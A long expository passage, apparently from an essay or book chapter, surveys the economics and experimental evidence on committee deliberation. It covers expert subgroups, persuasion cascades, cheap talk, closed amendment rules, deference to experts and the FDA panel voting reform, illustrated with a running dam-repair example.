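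The judges also gave better ratings to members who expressed confidence in the decision, though under the theory such statements should not affect the ratings. Because these committees always deliberated in private, the experiment tests the temptation to distort decisions but not the effect of moving from a public meeting to a pre-meeting.

A fully public meeting may also be less honest than Swank and Visser's basic model implies. Swank and Visser themselves show that members who know how competent they are may posture in public. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes (2018) in which transparency discouraged members from exchanging information and made them unwilling to change their minds.

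### Whom to persuade first

Once the three agree, they may still have to win over sceptics among the other twelve. The engineer may need to persuade only one of them. Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007) studies a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project and controls who sees the detailed report on it.

Each member will either gain G from the project or lose L, and doesn't know which. She can find out by reading a report, if there is one, at a personal cost c. Without a report, she approves if p, the probability she assigns to gaining, is at least L/(G + L). With a report, she reads it only if p is between c/G and 1 − c/L. Below that range she is too pessimistic for reading to be worth the trouble, and above it she is optimistic enough to approve without reading.

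If G = L = 10 and c = 2, a member below 20% is a "hard-core opponent", who rejects the project without reading the report. Between 20% and 50% she is a "mellow opponent", who needs to be convinced but is willing to read. Between 50% and 80% she would approve without reading, but would read the report if she got it. Above 80% she is a "champion", who would approve without reading the report even if she got it.

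Suppose two directors must both approve a project, and any project that benefits the second also benefits the first. The first thinks she has a 70% chance of gaining, and the second thinks she has a 40% chance. The sponsor does better to give the report to the first director. If she reads it and approves, the second's estimate rises from 40% to 40/70, or 57%, which is enough for the second to approve without reading. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The project passes 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the second director reads the report and the first follows.

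The cascade works only if the first director might say no. If her initial estimate is 85%, she approves without reading, so the second director learns nothing from her approval. The sponsor must then convince the second director directly, and the project's chance of passing falls from 70% to 40%. A director who wants her colleagues to follow her on dams should therefore sometimes vote against one.

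Adding a second person who can veto the project may help it pass. A hard-core opponent who sees a 15% chance that she would gain from the project would never approve it on her own. But if she is paired with a mellow opponent who has a 30% chance of gaining, and who gains whenever she does, the sponsor can give the report to him. If he approves, her estimate rises to 50% and she approves too. The chance of approval rises from zero to 30%.

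On larger boards, the sponsor should look for what Caillaud and Tirole call the informational pivot, the director most favourable to the project among those who would read the report and whose approval would sway enough of the others. She is usually not the director whose vote is needed for a majority. Suppose the sponsor needs eight votes, the eighth most favourable director puts her chance of gaining at 35%, and the directors' interests are nested as before. With the same costs and benefits, he should approach the most favourable director whose estimate is no higher than 70%. This assumes that the board can see who has read the report and hears what she found before it votes.

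If no single director's approval would convince the others, the sponsor has to let more than one director read about the project. With two such directors, the order in which he approaches them doesn't affect his chance of success. But if explaining the project takes effort, he should start with the more sceptical one, because he is then more likely to get a refusal early and avoid a second conversation.

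Cascades work only if members believe that their interests overlap. If a director can't infer from another's gain whether she would gain too, the sponsor has to convince each of them separately. The three engineers in a subgroup may therefore persuade each other easily but struggle to persuade a director who represents the company's customers.

A sponsor can also exploit uncertainty about who has read the report. Suppose that two directors each have a 40% chance of gaining from the project, and that if one gains, the other has an 80% chance of gaining too. If the sponsor openly gives the report to one of them, the project passes 40% of the time. He could instead distribute it secretly, so that each director has a 31% chance of receiving it and they never both do. A director who doesn't get the report thinks it likely enough that her colleague did, and approves. The project then passes about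 62% of the time, and in more than half of those cases neither director has read the report.

This scheme would fail if the two directors talked briefly before the vote, because they would discover that neither had the report. Private discussion among members can therefore protect a board from a manipulative sponsor, though it can also hide disagreement from the public. Its effect depends on who takes part and what they tell each other.

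### The Federal Open Market Committee after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is the best-known case of a committee that had to open up its deliberations. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks attend its meetings, but only five of the presidents vote at any one time. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, it agreed to publish verbatim transcripts five years after each meeting.

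Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress about the effect. Swank and Visser quote his prediction that members would turn to one-on-one discussions beforehand, "with public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". He thought each member might instead arrive with a final position and ignore what the others said. He was arguing against publication at the time, so his prediction is weak evidence that members would hold pre-meetings, but it shows that the chair saw them as an obvious way around the new rule.

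Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree. They built a dataset from the committee's deliberations to compare what members said about the proposed policy with how they voted, since a member might object to the chair's proposal in discussion and then vote for it. After 1993, members voiced less dissent. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage add that members less often spoke against a proposal and then supported it. Prepared statements also became more common, whereas earlier meetings had been full of interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks.

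Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) used data that Meade had gathered but explained the change differently. Meade and Stasavage think publicity made members reluctant to disagree and more inclined to follow those who had already spoken. Swank, Swank and Visser think members kept disagreeing, but in pre-meetings. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, because both explanations predict less disagreement in the formal meeting.

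If members kept their doubts to themselves, the committee lost information that could have improved its decisions. It may have lost very little if they raised those doubts over the telephone on Monday, although the public could not see who had argued for what.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used statistical analysis of the language in the transcripts to compare newer members with experienced ones before and after the change. They expected newcomers to react more strongly because newcomers have more of a reputation to build. After 1993, newcomers participated less in the policy debate and sounded more like Greenspan, which supports Meade and Stasavage's finding of greater conformity. But when the committee discussed the state of the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more data, apparently because they had prepared better.

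Hansen and his colleagues then measured a speaker's influence by whether other members later took up the topics the speaker had raised. Newcomers became more influential, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. This is a more favourable view of transparency than Meade and Stasavage's, but it is based on what members talked about, and discussing a newcomer's topics does not necessarily lead a committee to set better interest rates.

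Better preparation does not rule out pre-meetings either. A member who spent the previous week comparing notes with colleagues would also arrive with more data and a wider range of topics, which is what Swank and Visser's model predicts when the public can eventually check forecasts against events. Transcripts begin with the formal meeting, so they cannot distinguish that member from one who prepared alone. Diaries and telephone records from the days before each meeting would be more useful.

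## What an informed group with its own aims can get ratified

Deferring to the dam experts made sense on the assumption that they wanted the same outcome as the other twelve directors. But engineers may well want to spend a little more on engineering than the other directors do. Suppose the dam needs repairs costing anywhere from nothing to 100 million dollars, with every figure equally likely, and only the three experts know the true figure. The twelve want to spend exactly that much, and the experts want to spend 10 million more for a margin of safety.

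### How much a biased expert can tell the board

If the experts can only advise, they can say anything without penalty, and the board can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. If the twelve believed every figure they heard, the experts would add 10 million to it. The twelve would expect this and subtract 10 million. The experts would then add 20 million, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

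Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can still get through. The expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem stands.)

With a bias of 10 million, the experts have two credible messages, "under 30 million" and "over 30 million". The board spends the midpoint of the reported range, either 15 million or 65 million. An expert who knows the dam needs exactly 30 million wants to spend 40 million, which is equally far from both budgets, so she is indifferent between the messages. She prefers the lower budget if the dam needs less than 30 million and the higher one if it needs more, so she tells the truth. A cutoff at 50 million would not work, because the board would then spend 25 million or 75 million, and an expert who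 knew the dam needed 45 million, and so wanted to spend 55 million, would claim it needed over 50 million.

To get the general rule, put the cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the bias b. At each boundary the expert must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and they have to fit into a total length of 1. The expert can therefore send N distinct messages only if

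2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The experts can use n different messages only if 2n(n − 1) times their bias is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 therefore allows at most two messages, because three would give 1.2. A bias of 0.02, or $2 million, allows up to five, with boundaries at $4, $16, $36 and $64 million. The lower ranges are narrower because experts who want to spend more have little reason to understate what the dam needs. Once the bias reaches $25 million, the experts can't credibly tell the board anything.

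Without advice, the board would spend 50 million and typically miss the right figure by about 29 million (the root-mean-square error). With two messages, the error falls to about 18 million. If the board let the experts decide, the error would be 10 million, because they would always overspend by that amount. In this example, the board does better by delegating than by listening and then deciding itself whenever the experts' bias is below about 29 million.

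That comparison takes the experts' knowledge as given. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert chooses what to learn. He learns only which action suits him if he will make the decision himself, but he may gather information equally useful to both sides if he has to persuade the decision-maker. In that case, the decision-maker does better to keep the decision.

A board may gain little by keeping the final decision when the subject is complicated. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) finds that when there are many possible actions and much is unknown, an expert who can only advise may get exactly the action she would have chosen with full authority. A director who thinks a budget is padded can subtract 10 million from it, but if an engineer recommends one spillway design out of hundreds, he may suspect that it suits her better than him without knowing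 which other design to ask for.

A board might respond by choosing its experts differently. In *Advice and Competence* (2025), leaders face a trade-off between how often they get advice and how informative it is, so they sometimes prefer an adviser of limited competence.

### One proposal and a bad alternative

The three experts also write the only proposal the board votes on, which gives them power even if everybody knows the facts. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse a vote in which an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters reject it, the status quo remains.

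Suppose the board's ideal policy is 0, the subgroup's is 1 and the status quo is −0.4. The board dislikes departures from 0 equally in either direction, so it will accept anything between −0.4 and 0.4. The subgroup proposes 0.4, which passes, although the board would choose 0 if it could amend the proposal. The subgroup gains more when the status quo is worse for the board. It could get 0.8 if the status quo were −0.8, and its ideal policy of 1 if the status quo were −1 or lower.

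Romer and Rosenthal consider officials, such as school superintendents, who want the largest possible budget. Oregon law let a school district spend a set amount without a vote, but anything above that needed voters' approval. The set amount was based on the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal's argument implies that voters can be better off when officials may spend some money without their approval.

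In the dam example, the board gets a budget closer to what it wants if the engineer can spend some money without a vote. Suppose everyone knows that the board wants to spend 50 million, and that nothing gets repaired if it rejects the engineer's plan. The board would accept any budget up to 100 million, which is as far from 50 as zero is, so the engineer can get 100. If the company's rules let her spend 30 million without a vote, rejecting her plan would result in a budget of 30, and the board would accept no more than 70.

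The analysis covers a single vote, but a real board can reject a plan in March and ask for a cheaper one in April. The experts' threat therefore works only if there is a deadline or they can keep other proposals off the agenda.

### Why a board might give up the right to amend

A full board may have reason to agree to take-it-or-leave-it offers, even though they favour whoever makes them. The US House of Representatives has often voted under rules that stop members from amending a committee's bill, although a majority can decide the House's rules. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that the House can gain from these rules because they give committees a reason to become informed.

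In their model, the larger body first chooses between an open rule, which allows it to amend the committee's proposal in any way, and a closed rule, under which it must accept either the proposal or the status quo. The committee then decides whether to spend resources on gathering information. The larger body can see whether the committee studied the matter, but not what it found. Finally, the committee makes its proposal and the larger body votes.

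Under an open rule, the experts' proposal to the dam board is only advice. With the experts' bias at 10 million, the board can learn from the proposal only whether the dam needs more or less than 30 million.

Suppose that, under a closed rule, the board will spend 50 million if it rejects the proposal, and that 50 million is also its best guess of what the dam needs without any information. If the dam needs 20 million, the experts propose 30. The twelve can work out the true figure, but they accept because 30 is closer to it than 50. Whenever the dam needs less than 40 million or more than 80, the experts likewise propose 10 million more than it needs, and the board learns the true figure and pays the extra.

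In between, the board doesn't learn the exact need. If the dam needs between 60 and 80 million, the experts propose 90. The board learns only that the need is in that range, finds 90 no worse than 50 on average, and accepts. If the dam needs between 40 and 60 million, the board spends 50. The experts may want slightly more, but the board would take a proposal of 65 as a sign that the need was in this range and would stick with 50.

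Gilligan and Krehbiel measure the larger body's loss as the average squared distance between the result and what it wanted. This loss has two parts, one from imprecise information and one from a policy biased toward the committee's preferences. The table applies their formulas to the dam, with money in millions. With no expert information, the board's loss would be 833.

| Experts' bias | Open rule, imprecision | Closed rule, imprecision | Closed rule, overspending | Closed rule, total |
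|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | less than 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 308 | 53 | 100 | 153 |
| 15 | 433 | 180 | 225 | 405 |
| 16 | 464 | 218 | 256 | 474 |

The open rule has no overspending column because the board corrects for the group's bias on average. With a bias of 10 million, the closed rule raises the board's policy loss by 100 but lowers its information loss by 255. The board does equally well under the two rules when the bias is about 15.7 million.

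These figures apply if the experts study the dam under both rules. On the same scale, studying is worth 525 to them under the open rule and 880 under the closed one, because the closed rule gets them more of what they want. If studying takes effort they value at 700, they study only under the closed rule, and the board reduces its loss from 833 to 153 by giving up amendments. A board may therefore still want a closed rule when the bias is somewhat above 15.7 million. Once the two sides' aims are very far apart, the board does better to keep its right to amend, whether or not the experts study. A committee with extreme aims may even study too much, because part of what it gains from knowledge is a loss to the larger body.

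The argument depends on the board binding itself before it sees the proposal. Once the experts have asked for 30 million and revealed that the dam needs 20, the twelve would like to cut the budget to 20. If they can, the experts will expect the cut and stop revealing the figure. Gilligan and Krehbiel admit that the House doesn't literally commit itself in advance, since it votes on many of these rules after the committee has reported. They argue that precedent, standing rules and leaders who care about their reputations have much the same effect. A company board with a firm custom of never rewriting its experts' proposals may be in a similar position. The custom gives the experts a reason to do the work, even though each approval looks weak on its own.

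Besides using a closed rule, the full board could get informed proposals by paying for staff or appointing experts whose aims are closer to its own. According to Gilligan and Krehbiel, the House did all three in the 1970s, after failing in several sessions to pass national energy legislation. It set up a special energy committee with extra staff and members more moderate than those on many of the committees that had been fighting over the subject. The House let only the special committee offer amendments, and the legislation passed.

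### Do congressional committees serve the House or their own members?

In the rival account, committees serve their members' interests. Representatives from farming districts seek seats on the agriculture committee because they want larger subsidies. Each committee leaves the others alone in return for control over its own subject, and restrictive rules protect the bargain. Gilligan and Krehbiel quote Shepsle and Weingast, who attribute committee power more to the rules for proposing, amending and vetoing bills than to expertise.

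The two accounts make different predictions. If committees exist to serve their members, they should be full of people who want something very different from the rest of the House, and restrictive rules should especially protect those committees. If they exist to inform the House, most should have views close to the House's, and the House should be least willing to give closed rules to committees whose views are not.

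Gilligan and Krehbiel's own evidence is historical. Restrictive procedures spread from about 1870, as the number of bills introduced rose from 37,409 in the 1870s to 81,060 in the 1890s and their subjects became more technical. But political parties and congressional careers were changing too, and Gilligan and Krehbiel say these changes are hard to separate. They also point to the Ways and Means Committee, which received closed rules for its tax bills for 42 years and lost them in the mid-1970s, after the committee had grown and its members had become more junior and more liberal. This fits their theory, but a single case in which so much changed at once can't show why the House stopped granting closed rules.

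Later tests compared committee members' preferences with those of the whole House. In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?* (1990), Krehbiel used the scores that interest groups give members for their votes, and found few committees whose preferences clearly differed from the House's. Critics replied that such scores are crude, because a representative who looks average on most issues may still want far more for wheat farmers than her colleagues do. In *Comparing Committee and Floor Preferences* (1994), Londregan and Snyder allowed for measurement error and found substantially more committees whose typical member differed from the House.

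Studies of the rules also disagree. Krehbiel reported in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) that committees with outlying preferences were less likely to receive restrictive rules, as the informational account predicts. Dion and Huber argued instead in *Procedural Choice and the House Committee on Rules* (1996) that the Rules Committee uses the rules it writes to obtain policies away from the centre of the House. The two sides were still arguing over the evidence a year later.

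Neither account has fully displaced the other. The informational one explains why a majority might willingly limit its own choices, which is hard to explain if committees only take from the rest of the House. But it doesn't require committees to be selfless. Even in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee moves policy its own way in return for sharing its knowledge. That knowledge may well justify the shift in policy for one committee and not for another.

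### Who should control a company's board

Company boards face the same choice between using insiders' information and limiting their influence. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2008) studies boards made up of insiders and outsiders. The insiders run the company and tend to want larger investments than shareholders do, while the outsiders share the shareholders' aims. Both groups have useful information. The group that controls the board can make a decision after hearing from the other group, or delegate it.

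Harris and Raviv show that shareholders can do better with insiders in control than with outsiders when the insiders' information matters enough. Whoever decides gets only a coarse message from the other group, so control by outsiders wastes some of what the insiders know.

A variation on the dam example shows the trade-off. Suppose the right budget is the sum of an engineering cost, which only the insiders know and which could be anything up to 100 million, and a financial allowance, which only the outsiders know. The insiders still want to spend 10 million too much. If the outsiders decide, the shareholders' loss is 308, as under the open rule. If the insiders decide and the allowance could be anything up to 50 million, the loss is 252, with 100 from overspending and 152 from the insiders' imprecise knowledge of the allowance. If the allowance could also be anything up to 100 million, the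 loss when the insiders decide rises to 408, so the outsiders should decide.

Adding outsiders may not help, because outsiders in Harris and Raviv's model are tempted to leave the reading to one another, as the twelve directors are.

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, ask what managers will tell a board that both advises and monitors them. A chief executive who shares his information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the directors to see when they should overrule him. The more closely he expects them to monitor him, the more reason he has to withhold information. Shareholders may therefore prefer a board that is friendlier to management, because he will tell it more. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two jobs between separate boards, as some European countries do, so that a manager can ask for advice without giving his monitors information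 they could use to overrule him.

This argument works only if the chief executive values the directors' advice. If he thinks the twelve know nothing useful about dams, he won't tell a friendly board more than a hostile one, and the shareholders will gain nothing by giving up monitoring. The argument is also weaker if he is required to disclose what he knows, at least for facts that someone can verify, such as inspection reports.

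Directors also have to tell each other what they know. In *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (2014), Malenko assumes that explaining what one knows takes effort and that directors dislike voting against their colleagues. This pressure to conform makes boards worse at the moment of voting, because directors ignore their own evidence to stay with the group, but it also gives them a reason to speak up earlier. A director who has found a flaw in the spillway plan knows that if she fails to convince the others, she will have to either vote against them or support a plan she thinks is bad, so she works harder to persuade them during the discussion.

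Malenko finds that an open ballot, in which everyone sees how everyone voted, can be better than a secret one because the better discussion can outweigh the worse voting. This benefit depends on having a chance to persuade people before they commit themselves. If the three experts present a finished text on Wednesday and the chair calls for a vote ten minutes later, members still feel pressure to conform, but there has been little discussion for that pressure to improve.

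### A second informed group

A board that suspects its experts of bias could ask for another opinion. According to Li and Suen, Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that when two experts have the same data, consulting both is better than consulting just the one closer to the decision-maker's views only if the experts are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose the engineer says that the dam needs 70 million when it needs 60. A second engineer who also wants to overspend has no reason to correct her, but a customers' representative who has seen the same reports and wants low water bills would have one. If even the representative accepts a high figure, the twelve have good reason to believe it. The three dam experts all prefer extra safety, so they check one another's arithmetic but not the effect of that preference on their figures.

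Opposed experts may also search harder. Li and Suen describe Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that it is cheaper to motivate two advocates, each looking for evidence on one side, than one investigator to search both sides. The advantage may shrink if the advocates can hide what they find.

But Li and Suen find that when a committee's members have extreme and opposite biases, its expertise is worth little, even though decision-makers with a wide range of views will accept the committee. In their model, a decision-maker does better to appoint people less partisan than himself, because they pool their information more readily.

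Experts can also be biased towards their own subjects rather than towards a particular answer. In *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee*, Name Correa and Yildirim (2020) give the example of a university administrator who appoints one researcher from each discipline to vote on an interdisciplinary project. Each researcher can judge only one part of the project and gives that part too much weight. Members who have not managed to evaluate anything vote in the way that least affects the result. They vote no if a few yes votes are enough to approve the project, and yes if approval requires near-unanimity. A board that wants every decision to be unanimous therefore gives its uninformed members a reason to approve any proposal, since a single no would override everyone who had studied it.

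At the water company, a second group helps only if the twelve hear about its disagreement with the engineers. If the engineers and the customers' representative settle on a figure at a pre-meeting, the twelve again see only one recommendation. They may learn something from the agreement, provided they know that the two sides started out opposed and that neither gave its support in return for a favour on another matter.

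## What experiments and voting reforms show about deference to experts

Experimenters can give people evidence and see who sets it aside, which someone reading board minutes cannot do. People in laboratory experiments readily defer to experts. This is often sensible, but many keep deferring when the group would do better if everyone voted.

### Leaving the decision to whoever knows

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the argument that uninformed members should abstain in case somebody else knows the answer. They put 56 Princeton students into groups of seven, which they reshuffled after each of 30 rounds. In each round the group voted on which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Both jars held six white balls and two coloured ones, red in one jar and yellow in the other, and each student privately looked at one ball. A coloured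 ball identified the jar and a white one was no help, so each student had a 25% chance of knowing the answer. Nobody knew how many others did. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted.

When both jars were equally likely, students who had drawn a white ball abstained 91% of the time. If they all abstain, the group can be wrong only when nobody has drawn a coloured ball, so it is right 93% of the time, compared with 76% if they all guess.

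The experimenters also tested whether people abstain because they have no opinion and can't be bothered to vote. In some rounds, a computer cast extra votes for the first jar, whatever the truth. An uninformed student should then sometimes vote for the second jar, to cancel the computer's votes and leave the decision to those who know. Apathy would not explain such a vote. With two computer votes, 43% of uninformed students voted this way, compared with a predicted 36%. With four, 77% did, compared with a predicted 76%.

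The students followed the theory less closely when one jar was slightly more likely than the other. With no computer votes, 20% of the uninformed voted for the likelier jar, although the theory predicted they would abstain. With four computer votes for that jar, 58% of the uninformed voted against it, while the theory predicted 73%. Even so, the version published as *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010) reports that groups' accuracy, turnout and margins of victory stayed close to the predictions.

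### Deferring to someone who barely knows more

Informed students in that experiment were never wrong, so deferring to them is easy to justify. Morton and Tyran studied experts who make mistakes. They recruited 141 people at the University of Copenhagen and put them into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each group voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Every member gained 30 points if the group was right and lost 70 if it was wrong, and six points were worth one Danish krone. Members could not talk and saw only their own signals, but everybody knew how accurate all three signals were.

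The experimenters varied the accuracy of the signals. In the last two rows of the table, all members are equally well informed, so the abstention figure covers everyone.

| Accuracy of the three signals | Group's accuracy if all vote | If one best-informed member decides | Less informed members abstained | Group's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 83% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 90% | 83% | 42% | 84% |
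| 83%, 83%, 79% | 91% | 83% | 32% | 86% |
| 79%, 79%, 79% | 89% | 79% | 6% | 83% |
| 65%, 65%, 65% | 72% | 65% | 7% | 69% |

When the expert had a 90% chance of being right, the other two members should have left the decision to her, and they nearly always did. When her chance was 83%, all three should have voted, but the less informed members abstained 42% of the time.

Members whose signals were 79% accurate abstained 6% of the time when their colleagues were no better informed, and seven times as often when one colleague was four percentage points more accurate, though their own signals were equally accurate in both cases. Practice might explain some of the difference, since the groups in which all three members had 79% signals had already played other versions. But groups in which all three had 65% signals also hardly abstained, and they played that version first.

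Abstaining is even harder to defend when two members have 83% signals and the third has 79%. If the two experts agree, the third member's vote changes nothing. If they disagree, she can break the tie and be right 79% of the time, whereas if she abstains, a coin toss decides and is right half the time. Yet in about 30% of these votes, both experts voted and the third member abstained. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow a norm of "letting the experts decide", even where the theory gives them no reason to.

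Groups also sometimes ended up partway between the two sensible arrangements. When one expert's signal was right 83% of the time and the other two members' signals were right 79% of the time, all three voted their signals in 41% of the votes, and the expert decided alone in 30%. In most of the rest, the expert and one of the less informed members voted while the other abstained. This is the worst of the three patterns, because the two who vote often tie. It makes the group right 81% of the time, compared with 83% for the expert alone and 90% for all three.

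The groups' actual accuracy is weaker evidence of how much deference hurt their decisions. Groups with one 83%-accurate expert fell six points short of their best possible accuracy, but so did groups with three 79%-accurate signals, where almost nobody abstained. Some members voted against their own signals, and chance also affected the results.

Many people don't seem to adjust to how much more the expert knows. Of the 72 participants who played with both a 90% and an 83% expert, half mostly deferred to the 90% expert and voted alongside the 83% one, while another 47% mostly deferred to both. Earlier experience also mattered. Less informed members deferred to a 90% expert 97% of the time if they had previously played with an 83% expert, but only 83% of the time if they had previously played as equals. Habit may likewise make a board slow to defer to a real expert, or keep it from noticing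 that an expert's advantage has gone.

### When everybody hears the same expert

On the dam board, all twelve other directors read the experts' page and a half before they vote. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015) set up a similar situation with groups of seven and fifteen. Every member had to vote after seeing a private signal and an expert signal shared with the whole group. The expert signal was more accurate than any one private signal but less accurate than a majority vote based on the private signals alone.

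Most groups followed the expert most of the time. Some members consistently ignored the expert, but enough followed to decide the vote. In groups of fifteen, this made decisions much worse than in comparison groups without an expert. In groups of seven, the difference was not statistically significant, largely because some members of the comparison groups voted against their own evidence.

A hypothetical example shows why following an expert can do more harm in a larger group. Suppose each member is right 60% of the time and the expert 70%. If members ignore the expert, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of fifteen 79%. If most members follow the expert, either group is right 70% of the time. Following the expert therefore lowers the smaller group's accuracy by about one percentage point and the larger group's by about nine.

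Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest showing the expert's opinion to only a few members. In the same example, if two of the fifteen members vote with the expert and the other thirteen vote on their own evidence, the group is right about 80% of the time, which is better than if everyone ignored the expert or everyone followed her. It would be awkward to withhold the engineer's report from thirteen directors, but a board could get some of the benefit by asking directors to write down their views before they read it.

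Experts can also have too much influence when they speak to members privately. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, studied groups in which only some members had evidence, and each of these experts could recommend an option to her own audience. They found, in theory and in the laboratory, that such communication can make decisions worse when some experts have much larger audiences than others. For example, suppose a board of fifteen has five experts who are each right 70% of the time. If each has two followers, the board is right 84% of the time, the same as a majority of the five. If one expert has all ten followers, she controls eleven votes, so the other four experts cannot affect the result and the board is right 70% of the time.

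Formal delegation raises the same problem. *Liquid Democracy* (Campbell and co-authors, 2022) reports two experiments in which people could hand their votes to better-informed members. In a second treatment, they could abstain but not delegate. One experiment used signals of known accuracy. The other was an online perception test in which participants had only a vague idea of how accurate anybody was. In both, people delegated more often than they abstained, and groups that could delegate did worse than those in which everybody voted or people could abstain. Delegating a vote removes one source of evidence, as abstaining does, but it also gives the expert extra weight.

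A board also has to choose whether to hear from its experts together or separately. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Fehrler and Janas (2021) that compared delegating a decision to a group of experts with consulting them individually. Experts gathered information better when the decision-maker consulted them individually, but they combined it better as a group. Given this result, the dam experts' Tuesday meeting probably helps them pool what they know, though each may prepare less for it.

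### Facts that only one member knows

In all these experiments, each member's evidence points to one option or the other, so a vote can convey it. Real directors also know particular facts. Suppose one of the twelve owns a campsite below the dam and knows that it is full every August. This affects how dangerous a failure would be, but the engineers don't know it and can't learn it from her vote for the spillway.

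In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) found that groups often miss facts that only some members know. They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose him. In another version, each member read all of his bad points but only two of his eight good ones, although the four members had all eight between them, and only 24% of groups chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see the best option only if they combine their facts.

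Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all fifteen directors is almost certain to come up. A fact known only to the three dam experts comes up 66% of the time, and one known only to the campsite owner comes up 30% of the time. Social pressure adds to this effect. People look competent when they repeat what others already believe, while an unfamiliar fact takes effort to explain and others may doubt it.

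Later work has confirmed the pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies and found that teams perform better when they share more information, but share less when their members' knowledge overlaps less, which is when sharing would be most useful.

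Hidden profiles weaken the case for deference in a way that the accuracy figures don't measure. The campsite owner may be right that the engineers are better judges of spillways, but if she concludes that she has nothing to add, they will judge the spillway without a fact they need. She can still help the board if she shares what she knows before following their recommendation.

### How US drug panels changed their voting

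The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Panel members used to vote aloud, one after another, and each gave reasons. Since August 2007 they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes after the count. The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

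*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, compares transcripts from before and after the change. It covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after it. With adjustment for differences in the products, questions and panel members, the estimated fall is smaller, from 45% to 32%.

The obvious explanation is that members could no longer copy one another. The researchers argue that the discussion before the vote also changed. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before she votes can stay quiet during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what the others know.

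The researchers measured how widely each discussion ranged by using software that represents words as points in space, with similar meanings close together, and calculating how far each meeting's words spread out. After 2007, the spread increased by an average of about 3% in each of the software's 100 dimensions. Members also spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of their questions addressed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. These changes are modest, and a rambling meeting would also have a wide spread of words. But all the measures changed in the direction that the researchers' explanation predicts.

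In their estimates, wider discussion accounts for a little over half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but that doesn't rule out copying. It is also unclear from these statistics whether wider discussion caused the disagreement, since drugs that are hard to evaluate could lead to both.

The panels' advice may have improved too. Among drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy fell from 8.6% (6 of 70) before the change to 3.4% (5 of 145) after it. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. Panels recommended 67% of the new drugs they considered before the change and 72% after it, so they had not become stricter.

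Newer drugs have had less time for safety problems to emerge, so the researchers also estimated the risk over time. The fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not. For drugs that already had a boxed warning, the estimated risk of a stronger one rose, though this estimate was very imprecise. The evidence for better decisions therefore rests mainly on new boxed warnings, one of the three measures. Nobody can count the good drugs that panels wrongly rejected, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

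All the panels switched on the same day, so there are no unchanged panels to compare them with. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest during these years. The researchers allowed for this, and their main results held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out.

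In the same study, discussions also ranged more widely when members had attended more meetings together, perhaps because people are less nervous about raising an odd point among colleagues they know. The share of temporary members made no detectable difference. Long service in standing seats may therefore help members speak up, even if it also leads them to make the same mistakes.

### What deliberation is worth

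In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) asked how much worse the panels' advice would be with less time for questions. They used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate a model of fifteen FDA committees. In the model, members question officials and the company's representatives, update their beliefs after each answer, and decide whether to continue or vote. The researchers used an algorithm trained on members' explanations of their votes to convert the presenters' words into evidence for or against approval.

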